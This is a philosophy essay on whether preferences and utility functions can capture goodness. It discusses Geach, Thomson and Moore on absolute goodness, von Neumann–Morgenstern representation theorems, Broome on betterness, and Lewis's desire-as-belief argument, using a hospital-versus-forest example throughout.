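# Can preferences and utility functions capture what is good, or does knowing it take a faculty beyond computation?

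## What does it mean to grasp value in general?

Value theory is the part of philosophy that deals with what is good, what is better than what, and how anyone could know. Philosophers have long disputed how far a ranking can capture goodness. Many economists, decision theorists and philosophers think of value as a ranking of outcomes from worse to better, usually built from people's preferences and often written as numbers. Other philosophers hold that people know goodness through a distinct capacity, something like insight, feeling or perception, and some of them add that no computation could do what this capacity does.

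Suppose a county owns a valley of old beech forest and has money for one project. It can clear the valley floor and build a hospital, or it can protect the forest and leave the nearest hospital an hour's drive away. Which is better?

On the preference account, preferences, actual or idealised, fix what is good. Someone who holds this view would ask what the residents want, how strongly they want it, and whether they would still want it if they knew which illnesses the hospital would treat and what lives in the forest. The answers yield a ranking, and the better option is the one that ranks highest.

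A philosopher from the other tradition thinks this gets the order backwards. If the residents prefer the hospital, they do so because they think it is better, and they could be mistaken. To find out, a person has to understand both options clearly and then see, or feel, which is better. Value perception is any capacity said to make us directly aware that something is good or bad. It is called rational intuition when understood as intellectual insight, like seeing that an axiom is true, and value feeling when understood as affective awareness.

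### Good for whom, or good as what?

Both parties take the meaning of "better" for granted, though it isn't plain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* divides ordinary talk of goodness into four kinds of sentence: "pleasure is good", "it is good that you came", "she is good for him" and "that is a good knife". The hospital would be good for its patients. It might also be a good hospital, with clean wards and enough nurses, and a timber merchant might call the beeches good timber. None of that settles whether it would be better, full stop, if the valley had the hospital or the beeches. General value is goodness as such, as opposed to being good for someone or good as a thing of some kind.

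The British philosopher Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that there is no such thing as value in general, because of how the adjective "good" works. A red book is a book and is red, so the description splits in two. "Big flea" does not split that way, since otherwise a big flea would be a big animal. Geach called adjectives like "big" attributive and argued that "good" is one of them. Suppose one person sees only the colour of a distant object, while a sharp-eyed, colour-blind friend sees that it is a car. Together they can know that it is a red car. They could not establish that it is a good car by one finding that it is good and the other that it is a car. "Good" needs a noun to set the standard, and Geach thought "thing" and "event" too empty to set one. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism but a good fate for a man who wanted to be worshipped as a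 god, and Geach thought it senseless to ask whether it was a good event.

Geach thought "good" has the same meaning with every noun, even though what makes a thing good depends on what kind of thing it is. He compared it with "the square of". That phrase has one meaning, and the square of a given number is definite, but there is no single number by which every number can be multiplied to give its square.

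In *Goodness and Advice*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1999) came to much the same conclusion from a longer list of uses, arguing that all goodness is goodness in a way. People and things can be good for making cheesecake, good for England, good at chess, good to taste or morally good. St Francis was good and chocolate is good. If both simply had a property called goodness, it ought to make sense to ask which has more of it, but Thomson could make no sense of the question.

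Her target was consequentialism, the view that a person ought to do whatever would make the world go best. She also considered replacing "best" with whatever is better for more people, allowing for how much each gains or loses, but she rejected this too as a guide to what anyone ought to do. If I would gain a lot by making you suffer a small loss, that does not count in favour of my doing it. Applied to the valley, her view lets us ask who gains, who loses and what the county ought to do, but there is no further question about which outcome is just plain better.

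### Moore's case for goodness as such

G. E. Moore (1903), in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, held that "good for me" makes sense only if something is good absolutely. His main argument is that when I speak of my own good, the thing I get can be mine, and so can my having it, but the goodness of my having it cannot belong to me, any more than a thing can exist for one person only. So if it is good that I should have something, it is good absolutely, and everyone else has as much reason to aim at my having it as I do. On this analysis, if a patient's recovery is good, a stranger has as much reason to aim at it as she does.

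The argument is weaker than Moore supposed. It works only if "good for me" means "good, and mine", and an egoist can reject that reading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Many present-day philosophers reject it because they treat well-being as a concept in its own right. Moore himself gave up the refutation within a decade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), he conceded in *Ethics* (1912) that no argument could prove egoism false, though he still thought its falsity self-evident.

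Another passage of *Hedonism* bears more directly on the forest. Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody has ever seen or could see, one with mountains, rivers and sunsets in exquisite proportion, the other a single heap of filth. He thought it would be better for the beautiful world to exist. If he was right, a forest that no one visits could have value that no tally of benefits to people would include. But Moore, the most famous champion of this view, came to doubt it too. Later in the same book he allowed that unseen beauty might have little or no value, and by 1912 he implied that everything good in itself involves some state of consciousness.

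In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore argues that goodness is simple and indefinable, as yellow is. His reason is that whatever a definition picks out, we can still sensibly ask whether it is good.

### How much survives the critics

In *Simply Good*, Miles Tucker defends Moore by arguing that Thomson attacked a property Moore never needed. She took him to believe in a goodness shared by everything that is good in any way. Tucker agrees that this idea fails, because everything would trivially have that property. Even a thing that was good in no other way would be a good counterexample to the claim that everything is good in some way. Moore's subject was intrinsic goodness, the goodness a thing has by its own nature, and a prison can be good as a prison without having any.

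Tucker also questions the step from grammar to metaphysics. "Famous" behaves attributively in "famous philosopher", since someone can be famous among philosophers and unknown to everyone else. But some people, such as Barack Obama, are simply famous, so an adjective can evidently have both uses. Thomson considered this example and replied that we know what being simply famous is (being well known), whereas nobody can say what being simply good is. Tucker objects that Thomson now denies that "good" has this use because there is no such property, when she had originally argued from the lack of the use to the lack of the property.

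That seems right as far as it goes, so the logic of adjectives alone cannot settle the matter. Thomson's challenge still has some force. One could reply, within Geach's rules, that "good" here means "good state of affairs", but Tucker agrees with the critics that the kind "state of affairs", unlike "umbrella", does not supply a standard. He relies instead on Moore's claim that intrinsic goodness is a basic notion which people use whenever they ask whether the world is a good place. This will not persuade anyone who finds no such notion in her own thinking. The dispute then is about whether people are aware of anything when they claim to see that something is good.

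Richard Kraut rejects absolute goodness on different grounds. According to Arpaly's (2013) review of his 2011 book *Against Absolute Goodness*, Kraut grants that "good, period" makes sense. But he thinks that it doesn't exist, like phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed escaped from burning things, because we don't need it to explain our reasons for acting. Relief from pain is good for the patient, which is already reason enough to provide it. Adding that the relief is also good, period, counts the same value twice. Kraut also makes a moral complaint, imagining a mother who teaches her gifted son mathematics because mathematical knowledge is good, without considering whether it is good for him. He finds her cold. Arpaly doubts that the example proves much, since we expect parents in particular to care about their child's good, and the same woman would not seem cold if she were proving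 theorems alone at her desk.

Kraut tries to keep Moore's verdict that the beautiful one of the two unseen worlds is better, without appealing to a property of goodness. One box can be larger than another, he says, without containing more of something called largeness. Arpaly finds the comparison confusing and suggests he say instead that we have overwhelming reason to bring about the one world and not the other. She also asks whether a view that allows this much is still as provocative as it first sounded. A critic of goodness as such, then, may be able to accept that some outcomes are better than others without adding "for someone" or "of its kind". The grammar of comparison gives this idea some support, since on the usual account "taller" is basic and a tall woman is one who is taller than enough others. If "good" works like "tall", the county needs to know which outcome is better but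 doesn't have to decide whether the forest is good.

### Orderings and numbers

The betterness relation is the relation "at least as good as" between outcomes, and whether it holds does not depend on what anyone prefers. A preference ordering ranks options by what a person or group favours. A resident named Ines, for instance, might rank the hospital above the forest and the forest above a car park. A utility function matches an ordering by assigning higher numbers to higher-ranked options. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 match Ines's ranking, and so do 900, 2 and −40, because they put the options in the same order. A representation theorem is a proof that any ordering that meets certain stated conditions has a utility function that matches it.

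Such numbers can represent facts about what is better as well as preferences. If the forest is better than the hospital, whatever Ines thinks, then assigning 2 to the forest and 1 to the hospital represents that fact. The same numbers would also represent the preferences of a neighbour who likes the forest more. So a proof that numbers can represent betterness is no evidence that preferences make things good.

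### Structure, knowledge and what makes it value

People who argue about the valley can disagree about the structure of value. They may dispute whether any two outcomes must be either equally good or one better than the other, whether numbers can represent how good outcomes are, and whether those numbers can be added. They can also disagree about how anyone knows which outcome is better, or about what makes it better. On the preference account, preferences make it better. On a fitting-attitude account, to be good is to be a fitting object of favour, such as desire or admiration. Moore thought that goodness does not consist in anything else.

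An answer to one of these questions settles little about the others. Moore, for example, believed that people know the basic truths about goodness by intuition, yet he also added values together. Suppose someone admires a real waterfall. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, the admiring contemplation has some value *a* taken alone, the waterfall's beauty has a value *b*, perhaps zero, and the combination contributes a further value *c*. The total is *a* + *b* + *c*, which can be well above *a* + *b*. Idealist philosophers such as F. H. Bradley agreed that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, but they concluded that the parts lose their separate values in the whole, so nobody can compute its value from theirs. Moore's belief in intuition did not commit him to that conclusion. A preference account does not guarantee a complete ranking either,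 since Ines may be unable to rank the forest against the hospital.

### What "non-computational" can mean

When someone says that knowledge of value is not a matter of computation, the claim may be one of three quite different things.

Grasping value may mean having non-inferential knowledge of it, or knowing it without reasoning from other beliefs. Moore meant only this when he called knowledge of goodness intuitive, and he denied that intuition is infallible. The claim is about a person's grounds for a belief, not about what happens in the brain when the belief forms.

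Grasping value in general may mean having knowledge that can't be codified, or stated in full as rules that someone without the same sensitivity could apply. A wise county planner might judge case after case well and still be unable to write a manual that would let a successor who lacks that sensitivity do the same.

Or it may mean that the knowledge is not computable, so that no algorithm, in Alan Turing's sense of a finite step-by-step procedure, could work out the answers. This is by far the strongest of the three claims, and neither of the others implies it.

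Face recognition shows why. You recognise an old friend across a station at once, without inferring who she is from the distance between her eyes. If asked to write rules that would let a stranger pick her out from every other woman of her age, you would soon give up. Yet phones use an algorithm to recognise their owners' faces. In a typical system, a program turns an image of a face into a long list of numbers through millions of multiplications and additions, using settings acquired from training on many photographs. It then checks how close the list is to one it has stored.

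That program is itself a set of rules in a thin sense, since a clerk with enough paper and patience could follow it without being able to recognize faces. Philosophers who deny that value is codifiable generally mean that it can't be captured in principles a person could understand and be guided by. Unless they specify which kind of rule they mean, readers can mistake an argument against usable principles for an argument against any algorithm.

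You can check whether the woman at the station is your friend by asking her, and designers of face recognition programs rely on such checks to train and test them. No one has a comparable way to check whether the forest is better than the hospital, so the example does not establish that value perception is a computation. It does remove one reason for thinking otherwise, because it shows that an algorithm can produce a verdict even when the verdict comes at once and every attempt to put it into rules fails.

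This leaves more positions open than the usual contrast between preferences and intuition suggests.

| | Some algorithm could reach the same answers | No algorithm could |
|---|---|---|
| **No distinct faculty** | People work out what is better from preferences and other ordinary evidence, by steps a program could follow | The good is what fully informed people would want, and no procedure can settle that in every case |
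| **A distinct faculty** | Value perception resembles face recognition: immediate, specialised and computed | Insight into value outruns every algorithm |

Each position is compatible with a complete ranking of outcomes or one with gaps. The lower left-hand position is the easiest to miss because "faculty" and "computation" sound incompatible. Face recognition suggests that they are compatible. Some people lose the ability to recognize faces after a brain injury but can still read and tell a cup from a kettle, so it seems to be a separate faculty, yet an algorithm can also recognize faces. Value perception might be similar. A machine could then match a wise planner's verdicts in every case, and philosophers could still disagree about whether it was aware of anything good or had only computed the right answer.

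## What does a utility function represent?

Economists use the word "utilities" for the numbers that matched Ines's ranking of the hospital, the forest and the car park. In *Lessons from economics*, John Broome, who has held chairs in both economics and philosophy, complains that they use "utility" sometimes for a person's good and sometimes for the value of a function that represents her preferences. In the second sense, if Ines prefers the hospital, it has more utility for her by definition. It doesn't follow that the hospital is better for her, let alone better full stop.

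### From a ranking to numbers

The simplest representation theorem is that a ranking of finitely many options has a utility function if and only if it is complete and transitive. The *Tutorial on von Neumann-Morgenstern Theorem* defines both conditions. A ranking is complete if, for any two options *x* and *y*, *x* ranks at least as high as *y* or *y* ranks at least as high as *x*. If both hold, *x* and *y* tie. A ranking is transitive if, whenever *x* ranks at least as high as *y* and *y* at least as high as *z*, *x* ranks at least as high as *z*.

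The proof gives each option a number equal to how many options it ranks at least as high as, including itself. The hospital gets 3, the forest 2 and the car park 1. If *x* ranks at least as high as *y*, then by transitivity it ranks at least as high as everything *y* does, so its count is at least as large. If *y* ranks strictly above *x*, then *y*'s count includes everything in *x*'s count and also *y* itself, so it is larger. Completeness guarantees that one of these cases applies to every pair. Conversely, numbers are completely and transitively ordered, so they cannot represent a ranking that lacks either property.

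Since other numbers in the same order would do just as well, the gaps between these numbers mean nothing. To give them a meaning, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern (1944) looked at preferences among lotteries, which offer various outcomes with stated probabilities. In its usual modern form their theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
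- Transitivity: if she ranks *L* at least as high as *M*, and *M* at least as high as *N*, she ranks *L* at least as high as *N*.
- Continuity: if she prefers *L* to *M* and *M* to *N*, there is some probability *p*, greater than 0 and less than 1, that makes her indifferent between *M* and a lottery with chance *p* of *L* and chance 1 − *p* of *N*.
- Independence: she prefers *L* to *M* if and only if she prefers a chance *p* of *L* to the same chance *p* of *M*, when both come with a chance 1 − *p* of the same third lottery *N*, for any *p* above 0.

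Philosophers and economists have disputed every one of these conditions. If someone's preferences satisfy them all, there is a function *u* that gives each outcome a number so that she prefers lottery *L* to lottery *M* exactly when *L* has the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The theorem also implies that the only other functions that work in this way are those of the form *au* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are constants and *a* is positive.

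We can find Ines's utility function by assigning 1 to her best outcome, the hospital, and 0 to her worst, the car park. We then offer her a choice between the forest for certain and a lottery that yields the hospital with probability *p* and the car park otherwise. She takes the lottery at *p* = 0.95 and keeps the forest at *p* = 0.2. If she is indifferent at *p* = 0.7, the forest's utility must equal that of the lottery, which is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

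Independence now fixes her preferences among more complicated lotteries. Suppose she is offered an even chance of the forest or the car park. The forest is worth the same to her as a 0.7 chance of the hospital, so she can swap one for the other inside the lottery. That leaves a 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 chance of the hospital and otherwise the car park, which she should prefer to a 0.3 chance of the hospital. The general proof reduces every lottery in the same way to a single chance of the best outcome.

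### What survives a change of scale

Multiplying all of Ines's utilities by 10 and adding 5 gives another function that represents her preferences equally well. The table includes a playground that she ranks equal to a 0.35 chance of the hospital.

| Outcome | *u* | 10*u* + 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1 | 15 |
| Forest | 0.7 | 12 |
| Playground | 0.35 | 8.5 |
| Car park | 0 | 5 |

On the original scale, the step from the car park to the forest is 0.7 and the step from the forest to the hospital is 0.3. On the new scale, the steps are 7 and 3. Their ratio is the same, so it is a real feature of her preferences. The forest's number was twice the playground's on the original scale, but on the new scale the numbers are 12 and 8.5, so "twice as good" came from the choice of zero. Temperature works the same way. A day at 20°C has twice the Celsius number of a day at 10°C, but in Fahrenheit the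 numbers are 68 and 50, so it makes no sense to call the warmer day twice as hot, although one rise in temperature can be twice another.

A second person, Conrad, has the opposite preferences to Ines. He ranks the car park first and the hospital last, and whenever she prefers one lottery to another, he prefers the other. His preferences also satisfy all four axioms, because reversing Ines's ordering preserves completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. The function 1 − *u* represents them, assigning 1 to the car park, 0.3 to the forest and 0 to the hospital. Like Ines, he is indifferent between the forest and a 0.7 chance of the hospital, since that lottery gives him a 0.3 chance of the car park.

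A representation theorem can apply to two people who rank the same options differently, even though at most one of them ranks the options correctly by value. A proof that someone's preferences have a utility function is therefore evidence that those preferences are consistent, but not that she prefers what is better.

### Choice and desire

Economists often define preference by choice. In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) works with a definition in which a person prefers A to B if she would choose A when she could have either. This definition has to be adjusted to allow for indifference, because someone who is indifferent between two options may still take one, and that shouldn't count as preferring it. With that adjustment, a utility function is a compact record of what someone would choose.

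Such a record can rank an option higher even when it is worse for her. Broome brushes his teeth thoroughly twice a day, so by this definition he prefers thorough brushing to a quick swish. His dentist has hinted that it is wearing his teeth out. If the dentist is right, thorough brushing has more utility but is worse for Broome.

On a more ambitious reading, the numbers measure how strongly someone wants each outcome. John Harsanyi, an economist who used utilities in ethics, thought that they express the importance people attach to their various needs and interests. But the number 0.7 came from a question about gambling, so Ines's attitude to risk may have affected it. Kenneth Arrow noticed in 1951 that one could replace von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale with its square and describe the same person as maximising the expected value of the square root. Squaring Ines's utilities gives 1, 0.49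 and 0, which describe the same preferences less conveniently. Arrow thought that treating the original scale as a measure of welfare would let people's tastes for gambling govern how a society distributes its income.

Broome traces the mistake to Daniel Bernoulli, who showed in 1738 that a reasonable person can prefer $100 for certain to an even gamble on $200 or nothing. Bernoulli's explanation was that the second $100 does her less good than the first. But he assumed that one unit of benefit for certain is exactly as good for her as an even chance of two units or none. Broome finds this implausible. If an hour of thinking about philosophy is good for someone, an hour for certain may well be better for them than an even chance of two hours or none.

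The difference can be large. Suppose the hospital would do Ines 100 units of good and the car park none. If she is neutral about risk to her good, her indifference at 0.7 means the forest would do her 70 units of good. If her utility is instead a tenth of the square root of her good, the forest would do her 49 units, since a tenth of the square root of 49 is 0.7. Her preferences among lotteries are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether the forest would do her more or less than half as much good as the hospital.

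One could reply that "more good" just means whatever counts for more when we weigh gains against losses, in which case the forest does her 70 units of good. Broome thinks this reply is weak if it rests only on one person's gambles, since risk may be bad in itself, but that Harsanyi's theorem about combining the good of different people strengthens it.

### Can preferences define desire?

Some decision theorists have hoped to use representation theorems to define desire without any prior idea of it. To desire the forest to degree 0.7 would just be to have preferences that the theorem represents with that number. Theorems such as the one Leonard Savage proved in 1954 derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences, so on this view they could also define degrees of belief. The philosophers Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg reject the whole project in *Rejecting Representationalism*.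 They remark that representing a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic doesn't make it one.

In another of their examples, Sherlock Holmes has preferences that satisfy the axioms, and he has the beliefs and desires that the theorem assigns to him. If he were given Moriarty's beliefs and desires but kept his own preferences, he would no longer maximise expected utility given the beliefs and desires he then had. The theorem would still assign him the same numbers, because preferences are its only input.

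To rule such cases out, a defender needs a further claim that connects the numbers to the mind. Meacham and Weisberg argue that if this claim is about how people in fact think, psychology counts against it. A well-known example comes from a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. After subtracting 0.89*u*($1m) from both sides, the first preference requires 0.11*u*($1m) to be greater than 0.10*u*($5m) + 0.01*u*($0). The second requires it to be smaller, so no utility function fits both. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in 1979 that people consistently choose in ways like this.

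In a milder example, many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. One can always defend the theory by adding that they get a special thrill from grocery bargains. But we also say that a dieter who gives in to a craving has acted against what he wants. If utility includes every impulse that moves people, it no longer measures what they want in that sense.

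A defender could instead claim that the theorem is only roughly true of people. Meacham and Weisberg reply that rival theories, which Kahneman, Tversky and others designed to fit the experiments, are more accurate at the same level of abstraction. The defender could also limit the claim to people who satisfy the axioms perfectly, but no such people are known, so there is little evidence about how their minds work.

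The remaining option is to stipulate that "utility" means whatever number the theorem yields. No experiment could refute a stipulation, but then anyone who has utilities maximises expected utility by definition, and the advice to do so is empty. Meacham and Weisberg give the example of Jones, who wants nothing more than to drink the fine whisky in front of him and pours it down the sink. If rationality requires only that some utility function fit his behaviour, he has done nothing irrational, because a puritan who maximises expected utility would behave the same way.

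The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* contain a partial reply. Other formulas could fit the preferences of someone who satisfies Savage's axioms, but the best explanation of her preferences seems to be that they come from the beliefs and desires in the expected utility formula. This is reasonable for such a person, but it is a psychological argument that goes beyond the theorem, and it is weaker for people whose preferences violate the axioms. Measurements of preference may be good evidence of desire without defining it.

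### Numbers for betterness

Broome proposes keeping the theorem but replacing "Ines prefers" with "is better than" throughout. Transitivity then becomes the claim that if the hospital is better than the forest and the forest is better than the car park, the hospital is better than the car park. He thinks betterness satisfies the axioms fairly well, though not perfectly, and probably better than people's actual preferences do. "The Coherence of Good", a chapter of his book *Weighing Goods* (1991), defends the claim at length.

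On this reading, a utility of 0.7 for the forest means that protecting it for certain is exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of the hospital and a 0.3 chance of the car park. Ines's preferences are coherent, but they could still be wrong. If the correct figure is 0.9, she undervalues the forest. Conrad's preferences are coherent too, but if the hospital really is best, he ranks the options in reverse order.

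Broome has an example in which a whole population prefers the worse option without anyone being irrational or ill informed. A river is certain to flood one side of a valley, and nobody knows which. Flood defences would leave all the farmers modestly prosperous. Without them, half the farmers would be ruined and the other half, free of competition, would grow rich. Broome asks readers to adjust the details until they are sure that the defences are better. But every farmer is an optimist. Suppose each thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the river will spare her side, and gives wealth a utility of 1, modest prosperity 0.7 and ruin 0. Each farmer's expected utility is then 0.8 without defences and 0.7 with them, so they all vote against building.

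Going without can't be better for every one of them. If the left side really has an 80 per cent chance of escaping, the right side has only a 20 per cent chance, and 0.2 is far below 0.7. Broome is inclined to think the government should respect the vote anyway. But he takes this to be a point about democracy, since a vote can settle what a government ought to do without making the chosen option better.

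The betterness reading also lets philosophers apply formal methods to questions that don't involve anyone's preferences. Health economists often value a life by adding up its years, weighting each year by how well it goes. This is equivalent to assuming that the value of any stretch of a life does not depend on what happens in the rest of it. Someone who thinks that happiness in one's twenties matters more after a miserable childhood must therefore reject this method. Philosophers can use the mathematics to identify the assumption in dispute, but not to determine whether it is true.

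### Is desiring something the same as believing it good?

If numbers can represent both betterness and desire, an ideally rational person might be expected to want each thing to the degree that she believes it good. Becoming convinced that something is good would then be enough to make her want it, which would suit anyone who thinks that value perception can move people to act. David Hume disagreed and called reason the slave of the passions. The American philosopher David Lewis opened *Desire as belief II* (1996) with that remark. In that paper and an earlier one from 1988, Lewis sided with Hume and set out to prove that desire and belief in goodness cannot match.

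Let *C*(A) be a person's credence in A, or how confident she is that A is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *V*(A) be how much she desires A, on the same scale. The thesis Lewis attacked is that, for every proposition A and any rational person,

*V*(A) = *C*(A is good).

The argument also assumes that a rational person updates her credences in the standard Bayesian way. On learning A, her new credence in any proposition is the credence she previously gave it on the supposition that A is true, written *C*( · | A). The steps, in a common reconstruction, are these:

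1. *V*(A) = *C*(A is good).
2. The thesis must still hold after she learns A, so her new desire for A equals *C*(A is good | A).
3. Learning that A is true does not change how much she desires it. This premise has come to be known as Invariance.
4. Therefore *C*(A is good | A) = *C*(A is good).

The conclusion is that an agent's opinion about whether A is good must be independent of whether A is true. Lewis objected that no rule of rationality could keep the two independent. Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* that he made the equation fail by shifting credence among the cases in which A is false.

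Suppose A is "the county builds the hospital", and Ines is unsure both whether the county will build it and whether that would be good.

| | County builds | County does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **Building would be good** | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Building would be bad** | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Her credence that building would be good is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Given that the county builds, it is also 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, so the equation holds. Then a retired official tells her that most of the hospitals the county turns down would have done good. She moves 0.1 from the bottom right cell to the one above it, which raises her credence that building would be good to 0.7. Given that the county builds, her credence is still 0.6, because the left column has not changed. By the thesis, she should now desire the hospital to degree 0.7, but learning that the county will build it would lower her desire to 0.6, which violates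 Invariance.

The same problem arises without the official. Suppose Ines starts again from the original table and learns only that the county will build, or that building would be good, or both. Her credence in the bottom right-hand cell falls to zero, and her credences in the other three rise in proportion. Her credence that building would be good becomes 0.75, while her credence that it would be good given that the county builds stays at 0.6. Requiring desire and belief to be only roughly equal doesn't solve the problem, since Hájek and Pettit note that the gap can be very wide.

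Hájek and Pettit report the philosopher Graham Oddie's view that the result, if sound, would come as close as any argument could to reducing realism about value to absurdity. Oddie thought it unsound. If it is sound, it is also a problem for people who think that value depends entirely on desire. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) point out in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* that one can read "A is good" as "A would satisfy my considered desires". The algebra is the same, so the same contradiction follows.

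### Does learning that something is true change the desire for it?

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance. Lewis relied on the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, in which the desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways it could come true:

*V*(A) = Σ *V*(A and *S*ᵢ) × *C*(*S*ᵢ | A).

Jeffrey interpreted desirability as the value of news. "It will rain or it won't" is no news at all, so he set its desirability at zero. It follows that for any proposition B,

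*V*(B) × *C*(B) + *V*(not B) × *C*(not B) = 0.

Let B be "I will survive the day", and suppose surviving is always 4 units more desirable than dying. If someone thinks her chances are even, survival has a desirability of 2 and death −2. If she is 90 per cent confident of surviving, survival falls to 0.4 and death to −3.6. Once she is certain, survival has a desirability of zero, because it would be no news to her. So Invariance is false in the theory Lewis used. Bradley and Stefánsson add that a proof by Horacio Arló-Costa, John Collins and Isaac Levi, in *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995), also depends on Invariance.

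Lewis defended Invariance by considering possibilities so specific that each includes a complete hypothesis about what is good. He thought that we value each possibility according to the hypothesis it includes, ignoring our own opinions. On this view, if pain were the only good and everyone were about to suffer horribly for ever, that would be good, and learning new facts wouldn't change this. Bradley and Stefánsson object that such possibilities would have to include claims about their own goodness. Someone can accept that rain tomorrow would be good without accepting that there are also facts about whether it would be good for rain to be good.

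In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Richard Bradley and Christian List (2009) had already shown how to do without them. They treat each possibility as a pair consisting of a complete set of ordinary facts and a complete set of facts about value. If a person's credence in each pair is her credence in the facts multiplied by her credence in the values, Lewis's equation holds, and it still holds whenever she learns something purely factual. Ines's original table has this form, since 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. It lost this form when the official told her something that linked what the county does to what is good.

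Evidence of that kind is hard to avoid. If the county usually follows the advice of a wise planner, the news that it is building is some evidence that building is good. Bradley and List accept that such links occur, and say that where they do, one should give up Invariance and expect desires to change with the facts. This avoids the contradiction, but on Jeffrey's scale, Ines's desire for the hospital must drop to neutral once she is sure it is coming. If desire matches belief in goodness, her confidence that the hospital is good must change too, even if she has learned nothing about hospitals. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that only the numbers change and that the betterness ordering of possible worlds stays the same. To make this work, they let the content of "good to degree *i*" change with the person's state of mind.

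### Goodness that moves with the speaker

Hájek and Pettit had based their reply on a similar shift. Lewis assumed that "A is good" expresses the same proposition for everybody, however their credences change. But the phrase might be indexical, like "I" and "here", so that its content depends on who is speaking and when. If "the hospital is good" means roughly "I approve of the hospital", then the set of possibilities in which the sentence is true can change as Ines's credences change. After the official's remark, the 0.1 that she shifted into the "good" row might no longer belong there, so the equation need not fail.

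Lewis foresaw this and thought it too easy. For almost any degree of desire, a person believes some proposition to exactly that degree, so a match between the two shows little without a reason to read the proposition as "A is good". Hájek and Pettit answer that several established ethical theories supply such a reason, including theories in which calling something good expresses the speaker's approval.

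This view has trouble explaining disagreement. If Ines calls the hospital good and her neighbour denies it, each reports an attitude, and both reports can be true. Hájek and Pettit suggest that the two may assume their minds work alike, and so take a difference in attitude as a sign that one of them has gone wrong. That would give them a reason to keep talking. But the mistake would then be in how one of them formed an attitude, whereas a person who believes in general value thinks the neighbour could be wrong about the hospital.

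Their suggestion about "right" is easier for such a person to accept. Many philosophers think that the right act for someone is the one with the highest expected goodness, given her own credences. On this view, what is right for Ines changes with her evidence, while goodness stays fixed. Her desire to do something could match her belief that it is right without making goodness depend on her.

### Desire as expected goodness

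Another example counts against the original thesis whether or not one accepts Invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good if Ann survived, so by the thesis your desire that she survive is close to 1. You also think it would be about twice as desirable if both survived. By the thesis, your credence that this would be good must then be close to 2, which is impossible. If six friends fall in, and saving all six is six times as desirable as saving one, the thesis implies that your credence that it would be good to save any one of them can be no higher than one in six.

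A change of scale can make a phrase like "twice as desirable" meaningless, but it has a meaning here because the thesis fixes the scale, with 0 for what is certainly bad and 1 for what is certainly good. It means that you would be indifferent between Ann's surviving for certain and an even chance that both survive or neither does. The example also counts against versions of the thesis built on causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would bring about, not by what they are evidence for. Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek had suggested such a version in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* as a way to escape Lewis's proof.

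The thesis goes wrong by treating goodness as all or nothing. Someone can be certain that a thing is good and want something else more because it is better. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. If *G*ᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree *i*, then

*V*(A) = Σ *i* × *C*(*G*ᵢ | A).

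Suppose Ines thinks that with the hospital the valley's future is equally likely to be good to degree 10 or degree 4, and that with the forest it is certain to be good to degree 6. She should desire the hospital to degree 7 and the forest to degree 6. Her desire for the hospital depends only on what she expects if the county builds it, so the official's remark about the hospitals the county turns down makes no difference, and Lewis's counterexample does not apply.

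This formula appears to bring Invariance back, since supposing that the county builds and then learning that it does is the same as supposing it once. Bradley and Stefánsson think this conflicts with Jeffrey's theory, so they let the content of "good to degree *i*" shift. They mention but do not pursue the option of letting the desirability of "it will rain or it won't" vary instead. That option seems more natural for anyone who thinks that goodness doesn't depend on her state of mind. In the survival example, let surviving be good to degree 4 and dying to degree 0. At 90 per cent confidence of survival, the expected goodness of the day is 3.6, and subtracting this gives exactly Jeffrey's figures, 0.4 for survival and −3.6 for death. Jeffrey's scale measures how far an outcome's goodness is above or below the expected goodness. Survival falls to zero on this scale when it becomes certain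 because the zero point is reset each time the person learns something, but it is still good to degree 4.

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, tries to rescue the original thesis in a related way. Campbell argues that anyone who accepts the thesis must treat credence in "A is good" as the credence that something good happens given A, so step 4 holds automatically. But Lewis had argued in 1976 that no single proposition can have a probability that always equals a given conditional probability. Campbell replies that this would be a different argument and that its soundness is disputed. Broome's formula avoids the dispute because it uses the conditional credences directly and doesn't need a proposition whose probability always equals them.

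Lewis considered a simpler formula related to Broome's, on which *V*(A) is the credence that something objectively good happens given A. He didn't try to refute it, but he objected that it would make all rational people with the same starting credences and evidence want the same things. Someone who believes in general value may see nothing wrong with that. Broome's version doesn't require it, because the formula leaves open where the degrees of goodness come from. A follower of Hume can hold that people's desires ultimately determine that the valley's future with the hospital would be good to degree 10, while Moore could have used the same number and denied that anyone's desires had anything to do with it.

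## Can every comparison of better and worse be put in numbers?

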